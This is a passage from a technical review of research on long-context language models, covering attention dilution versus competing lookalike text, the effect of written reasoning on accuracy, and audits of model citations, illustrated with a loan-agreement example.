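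The larger commercial models held up much better. With 30,000 blank spaces, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o did not drop on the adding task and fell 7 points on arithmetic, while Google's Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on arithmetic. However, a Claude model's score on the general-knowledge questions fell 67.6 points to 14.6%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so something other than weaker reasoning probably contributed, such as answers in the wrong format.

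Du and colleagues propose a remedy that uses two requests. In the first, the model gets the full input and copies out the relevant material "WORD BY WORD". In the second, it gets only the copied text and the question. On arithmetic problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. A small part of that gain is unrelated to length, because the same procedure raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% without the filler.

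GPT-4o gained less on the two document-question tasks from the RULER benchmark. On the harder one, its score rose from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000. On the easier one, its score stayed at 88.2% at 128,000 tokens. Du and colleagues left out RULER results for the open models because those models often failed to copy the right documents and then scored lower than if they had answered directly. As with Parvez's two-pass prompt, if the model misses an amendment in the first request, it can't recover it in the second.

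### Length or competition

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that length is to blame. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a text and asked for the code, changing only the surrounding text while keeping the length and the sentence's position fixed. With random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence as filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96–100% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. With sentences of the same form as filler, its accuracy fell to 11–21% at 8,000 tokens and above.

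Liu also recorded how much attention the eight most relevant heads gave the evidence in 126,473 trials on five small models. The amount of attention explained 35–58% of the variation in the probability the models assigned to the right answer, while text length explained 2–8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B's performance held up until the evidence had lost about half of the attention it gets in a short text, then dropped steeply. Liu did not alter the attention, so these figures show that it predicts performance but don't establish that it affects performance.

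Some of the competing sentences give a different code for the same river. Each 32,000-token text contained about 50 such contradictions. Nothing marks which code is correct, so even a perfect reader could only guess. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97–100% without a contradiction and 25–52% with at least one. Sentences that had the same form but concerned other nouns barely lowered accuracy. Liu mostly measured the effect of contradictions. Every text of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one, so the effect of similar form alone at those lengths remains unknown.

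Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured how accuracy changes when the input contains passages that are on topic but don't help answer the question. They found these passages with a keyword search for the question, removed any that contained the answer, and mixed the rest with harmless text to fill inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. In one set of questions, Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy as the share of these passages in the mix rose from 0 to 100%, and the rise from 0 to 10% accounted for 58% of the total loss.

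Their explanation uses the same softmax arithmetic. Suppose the right passage scores 9, each lookalike scores 8 and each harmless passage scores 1. Among 100 harmless passages, the right one gets about 97% of the attention. Replacing ten of them with lookalikes cuts its share to 21%, and replacing the other ninety cuts it to 3%. The first few lookalikes cause most of the drop, so removing half of the 100 lookalikes later restores very little attention.

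Liu's strongest objection to Du and colleagues concerns the masked filler. In the secret-code task at 32,000 tokens, visible filler barely lowered accuracy, but masking the same filler cut it to about half. Masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which models don't encounter in training, and the gap itself seems to lower accuracy. Blank spaces are also an unusual input. On general-knowledge questions with 4,096 tokens of padding, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 57.5% with neutral text and 36.0% with blank spaces, compared with 59.1% without padding.

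That removes much of the support for a pure length effect, but it doesn't explain the results with the essays, which are ordinary visible text and contain no rival values for the numbers to be added. Liu accepts that length may still harm reasoning, and tested neutral text on the general-knowledge questions only up to 4,096 tokens. Gao and colleagues also found some support for a length effect. When they filtered passages out of their inputs, most of the improvement came from the shorter input, unless the filter removed nearly every lookalike. On present evidence, competition seems to cause most of the difficulty in finding a fact, while length may separately weaken what smaller models do with the fact afterwards.

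### Ten thousand documents in one input

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) separated two sources of dilution at the scale of a million tokens. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to read a collection of short documents and name the one that answers a web search query. Its accuracy fell from 95.8% with 500 documents (about 45,000 tokens) to 0.2% with 10,000 documents (about 950,000 tokens). In the layer where the model selects its answer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01.

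In the attention heads that locate the right document, the odds in favour of that document fell by a factor of about 2,800. Making the collection 20 times as large would by itself explain a factor of 20. The remaining factor of 140 arose because the document's score fell relative to the others. The dilution bound takes the scores as given, so it doesn't account for this larger part of the decline.

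The right document's best score dropped from 25.3 to 13.9 as the collection grew. This model processes each document separately, so the document's keys hardly change when others are added. The query must therefore have got worse, presumably because earlier layers had already mixed in material from thousands of wrong documents. Writing out a new step may not produce a better query, since the model has to form that query while reading the same input.

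Attention accounts for only part of the decline. The researchers included up to 24 near misses for each query, so a larger collection is also harder to search. A conventional search model, which compares the query with each document separately and has no attention budget to share among documents, fell from 95.5% to 20.2%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, without special training for the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2%. Its decline is close to the search model's and may be due mostly to the near misses.

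Two repairs based on the diagnosis worked fairly well. One multiplies all attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents, much as the margin of Bansal and colleagues would suggest. This raised the score at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%. The other uses the middle layers to select the 256 most promising documents and hides the rest from later layers. It reached 18.8%, and on a set of multi-hop questions it raised the score from 0.5% to 78.5%, compared with 79.5% for the search model.

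### What the dispute implies for prompts

Under either explanation, a second request that contains only the question and the copied passages should help, because it is shorter and has less text competing for attention. The quote-first prompts described earlier usually have the model quote and answer in one response, with the entire agreement still in its context window. The model can attend to the nearby quotations as it answers, but the input is no shorter, so the gains that Du and colleagues report from sending the quotations separately may not carry over.

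Which explanation is right matters more when deciding what to leave out. If length is the problem, removing any 50 pages should help about equally. If the problem is competition from similar text, removing 50 pages of unrelated schedules will help little, while removing an old draft of the same agreement could help a lot. Because a few lookalikes are enough to cause most of the harm, it makes sense to remove either all the old drafts or none.

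Liu recommends resolving contradictions before the text reaches the model. That is good advice for duplicate records but dangerous for contracts. Pages 12 and 231 of the loan agreement contradict each other on lease liabilities, and the analyst is asking which one applies in December 2027. The prompt should instead have the model quote both passages with their dates, so that it can use the dates to tell them apart.

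The theory also suggests that specific steps work better than a general request for more thought. A step can recover a passage only if its wording produces a query that matches the passage. "Has any later provision changed the definition of Borrowings?" shares words with the amendment, unlike "think carefully". None of these studies compared such wordings, so the advantage of specific steps is an inference from the mechanism. A longer trace gives the model more chances to form the right query, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that it will.

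Finally, the first request should tell the model to copy any clause that might be relevant, because an unnecessary clause does little harm in a short second input unless it resembles the evidence. *ReContext* (2026) describes a compromise for developers who can inspect a model's attention. Their software uses the attention to select passages that seem relevant to the question and repeats them just before the answer, but keeps the full document in the input. The model can then still use an amendment that the selection missed, but all the distractors remain too.

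## Controlled comparisons of answers with and without written reasoning

Researchers can measure how much written steps help on a long document by giving a model the same document and question under different prompts, or by switching its reasoning on and off. The mathematics of attention does not determine the size of this effect. In these comparisons, reasoning usually raises accuracy, but the change ranges from a small loss to a gain of more than 80 points, depending on the model and on what the question requires.

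### Early comparisons and the effect of length

For *LongBench v2*, Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) assembled 503 multiple-choice questions about texts of 8,000 to two million words, including legal documents, financial reports, novels and code. They tested 17 models with and without written reasoning. Each model either picked one of four options directly or wrote out its reasoning first and used it to pick an option. Reasoning raised the scores of the ten open models by 3.4 points on average. Individual results ranged from a loss of 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-72B to a gain of 7.0 for a version of Mistral Large.

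Some of that gain may have little to do with reasoning. On medium-length texts, the same Mistral model got only 19.5% right when it answered directly, below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because it often didn't name a valid option. Its score rose to 31.2% with reasoning, but part of the rise may come only from naming a valid option more often.

Zhu and colleagues took 257 of these questions and added 192 synthetic ones, for a total of 449 items of 10,000 to 128,000 tokens. Half of the synthetic items are simple needle tests, and the other half require combining three facts scattered through the text. The researchers ran seven models with and without reasoning. The two smallest, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did not gain consistently. For the five larger models, the change in accuracy depended on the length of the text:

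| Length in tokens | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 32,000 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +3.5 | −0.5 | +4.0 | +2.0 |
| 32,000 to 96,000 | +9.9 | +5.0 | +9.3 | +5.5 | +1.3 | +6.2 |
| Over 96,000 | +9.0 | +6.7 | +1.6 | +5.7 | +6.2 | +5.8 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps more on longer texts, possibly because a model has to take more steps to find the information. But the three length groups contain 199, 161 and 89 questions, so the average gain in the longest group amounts to about five questions per model. That group also has a larger share of synthetic questions (48 of 89) than the shortest group. If reasoning especially helps with combining three planted facts, the longest group would show a bigger gain even if length made no difference.

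In the full LongBench v2 results, the benefit of written reasoning doesn't rise steadily with text length. The average gain across the 15 non-reasoning models was 4.2 points on texts under 32,000 words, 2.4 points on texts of 32,000 to 128,000 words, and 4.1 points on longer texts. This comparison is also flawed because the researchers cut the middle out of texts that exceeded a model's context window, which must have removed some of the evidence. The case that the benefit grows with length is therefore weak, but the benefit didn't vanish on the longest texts, though one might have expected it to from the dilution argument.

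In the study by Zhu and colleagues, written reasoning did not improve most models' accuracy on the needle tests, which require only simple lookup, and it made some models less accurate. The models typically answered all of these questions correctly without reasoning, so the extra text could only lower their accuracy.

In a separate test on multi-hop questions, the researchers sampled many answers to each question and took the most common one. Accuracy rose faster with the number of samples when the models wrote out their steps, but it stayed well below what they would have scored if a question counted as correct whenever any sampled answer was right. So the models could often reach the right answer, but not reliably enough to make it the most common one.

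Asking for written reasoning made little difference to OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which scored 57.7% on LongBench v2 with the direct prompt and 56.2% with the prompt that requests reasoning. Both scores were higher than the 53.7% achieved by human experts, who had 15 minutes per question and could search the files. GPT-4o scored 50.1% with the direct prompt, 7.6 points below o1-preview, but this gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone because the models also differ in other ways.

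### Asking for citations without reasoning

In an ordinary needle test, the question often shares words with the hidden sentence, so a model can find the sentence by matching words. NoLiMa, a 2025 needle test, removes this overlap. For example, a question might ask who cannot eat a certain dish when the text says only that a character is vegan. Step-by-step prompting and reasoning models such as o1 gave better results than direct answering, but the task remained difficult, particularly beyond 16,000 tokens.

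Banerjee and colleagues adapted NoLiMa for the prompts described earlier, including the question about Stuart and brandade. They hid one sentence in passages drawn from books, using 15 lengths from 10,000 to a million characters (roughly 2,500 to 250,000 tokens). For each hidden sentence, they asked an easier question, such as who cannot eat fish-based meals, and a harder one that names a dish. They call these one-hop and two-hop questions, although even the easier one requires knowing that vegans don't eat fish. Each score covers one model, length and question type and is based on 16 trials, so one answer changes it by about 6 points.

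Banerjee and colleagues report that the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models were 9 to 19 points more accurate on inputs of 300,000 to 900,000 characters when the prompt asked for line citations as well as an answer. In the detailed scores, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 19 points on both question types at 900,000 characters. Gemini 3 Flash benefited most consistently, gaining an average of 14 points on two-hop questions across all lengths. GPT-4o lost an average of 22.5 points on two-hop questions across the ten lengths that fit its context window.

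Citing might help because the model has to write the line numbers before the answer, which makes locating the line a small separate step that the answer can build on. Banerjee and colleagues describe citation as a "reasoning scaffold" for this reason. However, the two prompts also differ in other ways. The direct prompt allows "strong, logical inferences", while the citation prompt restricts the model to the text and lets it answer "NA".

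Their experiment with news articles is cleaner, because the two prompts differ only in the request for citations and both require JSON. The model receives every article needed for a question plus 20 others, about 58,000 tokens in all. Three proprietary models answered 50 questions and three open models answered 200:

| Model | Questions | Answer only | Answer with citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 82% | 86% |
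| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 68% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 80% | 78% |
| GLM-5.2 | 200 | 88% | 88.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 75% | 54% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 200 | 75.5% | 48.2% |

GPT-5's score changed by two questions and Gemini's by one, which could easily be chance. Sonnet's gain of seven questions is more substantial. GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron lost much more than the reported sampling error of 6 to 7 points. These two models seem to have trouble answering and citing at the same time, so a citation requirement shouldn't be expected to make every model more accurate.

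### Adding reasoning, and what citations cost

Banerjee and colleagues next compared the citation-only prompt with plain reasoning, in which the model writes up to three sentences of reasoning without citations. Averaged over ten models, plain reasoning was 8.5 points more accurate on one-hop questions and 27.2 points more accurate on two-hop questions. Every model answered two-hop questions more accurately with plain reasoning than with the citation-only prompt, with gains from 5.9 points for GPT-5 to 68.8 points for GPT-OSS-120B.

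They then kept the citations and added the three sentences of reasoning. This version also beat the citation-only version, but by just 2.2 points on one-hop questions and 12.3 on two-hop questions. On one-hop questions, adding the reasoning helped five models, hurt three and left two unchanged, while on two-hop questions it helped all ten.

Since both comparisons use the same baseline, subtracting one gain from the other shows how much lower the models scored when they had to cite as well as reason. The difference is about 6 points on one-hop questions and 15 on two-hop questions. For models with both figures, the two-hop results are as follows:

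| Model | Gain from plain reasoning | Gain from reasoning with citations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +31.3 | +25.5 | 5.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | +42.3 | +23.6 | 18.7 |
| o3-mini | +33.3 | +12.0 | 21.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +68.8 | +23.6 | 45.2 |
| Average of ten models | +27.2 | +12.3 | 14.9 |

Requiring citations appears to remove more than half of the benefit of reasoning on two-hop questions. But unlike the plain-reasoning prompt, the citation prompts also require JSON and restrict the model to the text, so the citations may not account for all of the loss.

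That restriction is a serious problem for the brandade question, which can't be answered from the text alone. A model that follows the restriction strictly should answer "NA", which the researchers count as wrong. The version with reasoning and citations also includes an instruction that the model may need to infer unstated details, which conflicts with the restriction.

Another of their experiments suggests that this matters. They added a second sentence to the text that supplies the missing fact, such as that brandade is made with salted cod. With this sentence, GLM-5.2 answered 79% of the two-hop questions correctly under the citation-only prompt. Without it, the model averaged 54% on inputs of up to 100,000 characters, which should have been easier. Citations would therefore probably reduce accuracy less on a question like the bank analyst's, where the agreement and the company's forecasts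 contain all the facts.

Reasoning's advantage also depends on how badly the citation-only prompt does. Banerjee and colleagues do not compare reasoning with direct answers, but their figures allow a rough estimate if the averages weight every length equally. On two-hop questions, GPT-5 scored 5.4 points lower with citations than with direct answers, and 5.9 points higher with plain reasoning than with citations. By this estimate, reasoning added only about half a point to its direct-answer score, which was already 98%. The same calculation gives gains of about 8 points for GPT-4o, 30 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 36 for o3-mini.

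The figure for o3-mini is odd because o3-mini is a reasoning model that writes a trace under every prompt, so the three visible sentences add little to what it can already do. A likelier cause is the accompanying hint that some details may not be stated directly, which could have led the model to look for a vegan instead of the word "brandade". If so, part of the gain attributed to reasoning in these experiments comes from a useful instruction about the task.

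For someone who needs citations anyway, the evidence favours asking for reasoning as well when a question requires an inference, and this adds only three sentences to the response. A developer who also wants the accuracy that reasoning gives without citations could ask for the citations in a separate request. But the model would then choose them after answering, and they might have little to do with how it reached the answer.

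### Right answers with missing citations

The news experiment also measured joint accuracy, the share of questions for which a model both answered correctly and cited every required line. GPT-5 answered 43 of the 50 questions correctly (86%) and cited every required line for 18 (36%), but did both for only 14 (28%). Joint accuracy was also 28% for Gemini 3 Flash, and it was 8% for Sonnet 4.5. Among the open models, GLM-5.2 reached 30%, and GPT-OSS-120B reached 2% despite answering 54% of the questions correctly.

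About a third of GPT-5's right answers came with complete citations, which is close to the 29% maximum in DocScope, where models had to draw boxes around the evidence. According to Banerjee and colleagues, models often cited only one of the two necessary facts. Such a citation is accurate but does not establish the answer.

Despite the low scores, models can list two lines. In a synthetic test with 10,000 characters of unrelated one-sentence facts, every leading model that Banerjee and colleagues tested gave the right answer with both required lines at least 98% of the time. In the news experiment, each question has two to four required facts from different articles. A model fails if it misses one, even if it cites another sentence that reports the same thing. This strict measure depends on the annotators having found all the valid evidence, and Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that real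 questions may have several valid sets of evidence.

A missing citation can also correctly reflect that the model did not use the line. In the test with the added sentence about brandade, GPT-4o cited the line about the vegan character 71% of the time but the line about the dish only 21% of the time. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 65% and 21%. Both models may well have learned in training what brandade is. If so, they could answer without the line about the dish, and the prompt's instruction was to cite only lines on which the answer was based.

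Banerjee and colleagues report only answer accuracy for the prompt that combines reasoning with citations, so it is unclear whether the reasoning also makes the citations more complete. That question may matter more than accuracy to someone who has to check the answers.

### Switching reasoning on and off

Many models released since 2025 have a thinking mode that developers can turn on or off. The difference between the modes can be enormous. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) describes tests of a Qwen and a Gemma model on lists of records. One task is to return the record at a given position in the list, and the other is to count how many records belong to a category. Each result covers 300 inputs:

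| Task | Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record at a given position | Qwen | 13.0% | 97.7% |
| Record at a given position | Gemma | 26.3% | 78.0% |
| Count in a category | Qwen | 32.3% | 96.0% |
| Count in a category | Gemma | 30.3% | 61.7% |

Written steps are unusually helpful for counting, because a model can keep a running tally in its trace instead of producing the total in one go. Bai and colleagues told their question writers to avoid counting large numbers, which may be one reason the gains on LongBench v2 were so much smaller. The two modes also had different instructions and limits on output length, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gain of 85 points.

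*LongBench Pro* (2026) tested models on a broader collection of long-document tasks in English and Chinese. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 40.8 with thinking on, and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 40.3 with thinking off, so written reasoning made up for an eightfold difference in size. Models trained to reason also benefited more from reasoning in writing than models that were only prompted to do so. This fits the modest results of 2024, when most of the models had no such training.

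Not all newer models benefit from written reasoning. *LongSocialBench* (2026) tests understanding of long online discussion threads. Step-by-step prompts raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 9.9 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 8.3, but several other models improved little or got worse. A gain measured on one model may therefore not carry over to another, even on the same documents.

The effect of thinking also depends on the type of question. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) compares answers with and without thinking on images of documents and charts. Thinking helped with charts that require calculation, but it helped less, and sometimes hurt, when the model only had to extract information. The paper attributes the losses to "overthinking-induced hallucinations". The extraction results agree with those from needle tests in early 2025. For the analyst, thinking should help calculate the leverage ratio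 but do little to help find which bank issued the loan.

A model with thinking turned on may reason less when its input is long. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B wrote about 8,000 tokens of reasoning on a set of mathematics problems under normal conditions, but fewer than 3,800, a 53% drop, when the same problems came with a long input. With thinking off, its responses shrank by only 19%. A comparison of the two modes on long documents may therefore understate what reasoning could do.

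Reasoning can also make a later lookup less reliable. *RecaLLM* (2026) gave models a long list of keys and values and asked them to return the value for one key. The prompt either stated the key or gave a mathematics problem that the model had to solve to obtain it. Every model was substantially worse at the lookup after reasoning, at all lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, although its accuracy on the mathematics stayed about the same. The paper calls this effect "lost in thought".

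That experiment changes the question as well as the amount of reasoning, so it does not show that a direct answer would have been better. The model has to work out what the key is before it can look it up. But the experiment is evidence that a written step won't always give the model a good search query. For the loan agreement, this suggests having the model quote the limit on page 187 before it calculates the ratio, so that it does not have to search back through 240 pages after a long calculation.

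### Questions that stay hard with written steps

Since the gains vary so much with the task, it would help to know what makes a question about a long document difficult in the first place. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, analysed 6,550 questions from 17 sources, with texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They measured three properties of each question besides the length of the text:

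- Evidence scope is the share of the text that consists of evidence.
- Evidence dispersion is the share of all the other text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence.
- Reasoning depth is the number of operations in the longest chain from evidence to answer. Lookups that do not depend on each other count as one level.

The analyst's question has a tiny scope because its evidence is three short passages in 240 pages. The first passage is on page 12 and the last is on page 231, so they span about 219 of the 240 pages, a dispersion of roughly 0.91. The depth is four because the model looks up the passages, adds lease liabilities to borrowings, divides by earnings and compares the result with the limit.

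Qin and colleagues ran four models three times on each question, always asking for step-by-step reasoning. They then estimated how the score changes when one property rises from the 25th to the 75th percentile within its source, holding the other properties, the source and the model constant. A larger scope lowered the score by 2.1 points, greater depth by 1.6, greater dispersion by 1.1 and a longer text by 1.7. The properties of the question thus mattered about as much as text length, which is usually reported for benchmarks.

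The same increase in length lowered scores by 2.0 points when the evidence was widely spread out (high dispersion) and by 1.1 points when dispersion was low. The researchers describe performance on dispersed evidence as degrading "sharply", which seems too strong for a difference of less than one point. They found a similar difference for scope, but could not establish one for depth.

These figures are averages over all four models. A larger scope went with lower scores on average, but with higher scores for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The depth figures are uncertain because they come from a model's reconstruction of the reasoning, and a second model assigned the same depth to only 66% of the questions.

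The difficulties add up. Models scored 5.4 points below their average on 164 questions that were above the median for their source on all three properties but not extreme on any. They did worst on questions high in both dispersion and depth, scoring 8.0 points below average, although 62% of those questions came from a single source whose questions require counts and comparisons across scientific articles.

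Because Qin and colleagues asked for reasoning in every prompt, their study cannot show how much the steps helped. It does show that questions with dispersed evidence and long chains of inference remain harder even when models write out their steps. Splitting the analyst's question into separate requests for the definition, the limit and the later amendments would give each request less dispersed evidence and a shorter chain of inference. The study did not test this, and the analyst would still need to know which questions to ask.

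## Audits of cited pages and passages against human annotation

The bank's analyst needs both the right answer about the leverage limit and the pages that prove it. Most of the comparisons so far counted only right answers. Audits also check the citations, either by comparing them with the pages that human annotators marked as necessary or by judging whether each cited passage supports its claim. Leading models now cite most of the right pages, but they give complete evidence far less often than correct answers. Reasoning before answering has improved the citations of some models and worsened those of others.

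### How auditors score citations

The question about the loan agreement requires pages 12, 187 and 231. Suppose a model cites pages 12, 187 and 40. Precision is the share of cited pages that are required, and recall is the share of required pages that the model cited. Both are two out of three here, or 67%. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This also gives 67%. F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, so a model can't score well by citing every page or only its highest-confidence page.

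| Cited pages | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 187, 40 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 12, 187 | 100% | 67% | 80% |
| 12, 187, 231, 40 | 75% | 100% | 86% |
| All 240 pages | 1% | 100% | 2% |

A response that cites only pages 12 and 187 misses the amendment but still gets an F1 score of 80%, just six points less than one that cites all the evidence and one unnecessary page. F1 gives every required page the same weight, even when missing one reverses the conclusion.

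Auditors can also score support for each claim, without anyone marking the necessary pages in advance. In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) split each response into statements and had GPT-4o judge them. For recall, a statement gets 1 point if its cited passages fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. A statement without a citation gets 1 point if it only introduces, summarises or reasons from the rest of the response, and 0 otherwise. Precision is the share of citations that support at least part of their statement.

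"Recall" has a different meaning under this method, which checks only what the response contains. The response that misses the amendment would get 100% for both precision and recall, because its two quotations are accurate and its calculation needs no citation. An F1 score for claims is therefore not comparable with an F1 score for pages.

### DocScope's pages, boxes and facts

DocScope, a May 2026 benchmark by Feng and colleagues, compares the pages and boxes a model cites, and the facts it states, with human annotations. Its prompt tells the model to reason step by step, to end every sentence that states a fact from the document with a citation, and to put the answer last. Each citation contains a page number and the coordinates of a box around the evidence. All of DocScope's main results therefore come from written reasoning with citations, and it has no results without reasoning for comparison.

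GPT-5.5 judges whether the model's boxes cover the regions that annotators marked, and Qwen3.6-Plus judges the facts and the answer. The judges score boxes and facts only on required pages that the model found, so a missed page does not also lower those scores. The table gives the results for the six proprietary models. The last two columns cover only correct answers, and the second of these is calculated from the detailed results.

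| Model | Correct answers | Page F1 | Strict region F1 | Facts stated correctly | Complete pages, boxes and facts | Complete pages and facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% | 87.6 | 39.7 | 68.7% | 14% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.0% | 86.0 | 42.9 | 77.4% | 17% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 84.0 | 44.5 | 72.1% | 23% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 68.1% | 83.8 | 36.2 | 70.7% | 19% | 59% |
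| Qwen3.6 Plus | 66.8% | 78.9 | 29.6 | 66.4% | 9% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.7% | 78.4 | 57.4 | 59.4% | 29% | 57% |

Of GPT-5.4's correct answers, 29% had a complete evidence chain and 52% had a partly reliable one. Feng and colleagues class the remaining 19% as completely unreliable, a label that may overstate the problem. In the detailed results, an answer that misses a required page nearly always counts as incomplete on boxes and facts too, so an answer that cites four of five required pages could be classed as completely unreliable.

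The final column is more useful than the one before it for readers willing to read a whole page. Between 50% and 63% of correct answers had every required page and fact, and many of these mainly lacked an accurate box. That is much better than 29%, but roughly four or five in ten correct answers still had a page missing or a fact wrong or left out.

The box scores are also hard to interpret because, under the judge's instructions, a region generally counts as covered however large the model's box is. When Feng and colleagues gave models only the required pages, the stronger models drew smaller boxes, and their strict region scores fell. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had originally drawn two large boxes that happened to include the right row of a table. With fewer pages to search, it drew a small box around the wrong row. The large boxes scored better, but a reader would still have had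 to find the row within them.

Formatting affects the fact scores because the judge accepts a fact only if it comes directly before a citation in the exact bracketed format, with the right page number. A model that correctly reports a figure but cites it as "on page 14" gets no credit for it. Some facts counted against a model may therefore be correct but have badly formatted citations.

Models also differed in how often they correctly identified questions with no answer in the document. GPT-5.4 identified 44.9% of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro 75.5%, and the open model Qwen3-VL-235B 85.7%. However, Qwen3-VL-235B answered only 48.9% of the answerable questions correctly, so its high score on the unanswerable ones may partly reflect a tendency to decline to answer.

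### Finding the page and reading it correctly

To find out where the errors arise, Feng and colleagues gave four models progressively more of the human annotation: first only the required pages, then also descriptions of the relevant regions, and finally the individual facts. Providing only the required pages raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by 4.1 points and Qwen3-VL-235B's by 11.6. Adding the region descriptions helped little. Adding the facts produced the largest gain for every model and brought Sonnet to 92.0%, compared with about 70% under normal conditions.

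Feng and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is in extracting facts from the page, and an examination of nearly 200 errors supports this. When a model had found roughly the right region but stated a fact incorrectly, 76.5% of the errors were misreadings of text, tables, charts or other visual content. However, the list of facts does more than correct misreadings, because the annotators had already decided which facts mattered. For a question that asks how many items a report contains, a complete list nearly gives away the answer. The benchmark also favours documents with many figures and tables, so misreading is probably less of a problem in a loan agreement that is mostly plain text.

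Models can evidently reason incorrectly even from accurate evidence. With the facts supplied, Sonnet still got 8% of the questions wrong, and the much smaller Ministral3-8B got 21.4% wrong.

Accuracy generally fell as the number of required pages rose, and fell more clearly when those pages had large gaps between them or formed several separate clusters. Whether the evidence came early or late in the document had no clear effect. These are simple comparisons between groups of questions, though. When Qin and colleagues held other properties constant, greater dispersion of the evidence lowered scores by only about one point.

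### The benchmarks of 2024

DocScope builds on benchmarks that measured parts of the same task. MMLongBench-Doc (Ma et al., 2024) has 1,062 questions about complete documents, with evidence pages marked by hand. It didn't require models to name those pages, so its scores measure only the answers. Other researchers have since used the annotations to test page selection. *DocPilot* (2026) reports that its system, running on GPT-5.4, found 95.0% of the required pages with a precision of 55.8%, so a reader would also have to check many unnecessary pages.

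Zhang and colleagues scored citations using LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of 1,000 questions in English and Chinese. The average text length in its six datasets ranges from about 4,600 words to 35,600 words or characters. The model reads the whole text, with every sentence numbered, and cites sentences as it answers. Average citation F1 was 67.2 for Claude 3 Sonnet, 65.6 for GPT-4o and 40.4 for Llama 3.1 70B. On 50 questions modelled on real use, which had the longest texts, GPT-4o's score fell to 46.7. Its citations were also long, averaging 220 tokens, or about six sentences.

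GPT-4o's correctness score fell from 78.2 to 69.4 when it cited sources while answering, but Claude 3 Sonnet's barely changed. Zhang and colleagues also had GLM-4 answer first and add citations in a separate step. This preserved the quality of the answers, but citation F1 fell from 65.4 to 57.3 when GLM-4 had to search the whole text for support. When it received only sentences selected by a search program, citation F1 rose to 79.1, but correctness fell to 79% of its normal level, presumably because the selection left out material that the answers needed.

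Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Attribute or Abstain*, found less conflict between citing evidence and answering well. They tested five models on six collections of scientific, legal, government and web texts. When GPT-4 cited passages as it answered, its evidence score was 60.3, compared with 47.2 when a search program looked for evidence afterwards. Its answer quality was almost the same, at 55.0 and 54.8. Most of these answers are only a few words long, so citations may have disrupted them less than the longer responses in LongBench-Cite.

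Smaller models cited evidence poorly without the search program. Mistral 7B's evidence score was 26.3 when it cited passages itself and 46.2 when the program found them. Small models also cited poorly on LongBench-Cite, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to citations in the wrong format. They then trained two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters on 44,600 examples with citations, which scored 72.0 and 69.2, both above GPT-4o.

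Buchmann and colleagues also tested whether poor evidence predicts a poor answer. It did for answers that state a single fact, but not for those that combine several, because models had trouble citing support for complex claims even when the claims were right. An analyst who asks for the name of the lender therefore has reason to doubt the answer if the cited page doesn't contain it. A badly cited answer about the leverage ratio may still be correct, even if the cited pages aren't enough to verify it.

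### How much text a citation should cover

Single-sentence citations are convenient for readers but may be a poor way to measure what models can do. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four open models on the English part of LongBench-Cite and divided the texts into numbered blocks of 1 to 32 sentences. Because larger blocks contain more text, they compared only statements that cited similar amounts. For statements that cited 8 to 15 sentences in total, Llama 3.3 70B had a citation F1 of 0.37 with single-sentence blocks and 0.67 with eight-sentence blocks. Blocks of four or eight sentences were best in 12 of 16 comparisons, and block size made little difference to answer correctness.

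One reason is that a sentence often depends on its neighbours. "It was founded in 1960" supports a claim about a university only if the reader can see what "it" refers to. Another reason is that an eight-sentence block is scored as relevant if any part of it supports the statement, whereas eight separately cited sentences each have to be relevant. Some of the improvement in precision therefore comes from the scoring rule. Recall isn't affected, because the judge reads all the cited text together.

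Block size can change which model scores best. For statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.54 with two-sentence blocks, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.40 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.39. With four-sentence blocks, both larger models scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B. These results support OpenAI's advice to cite blocks such as contract paragraphs, and they are a reason not to choose a model based on one citation benchmark.

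### Newer models still leave evidence out

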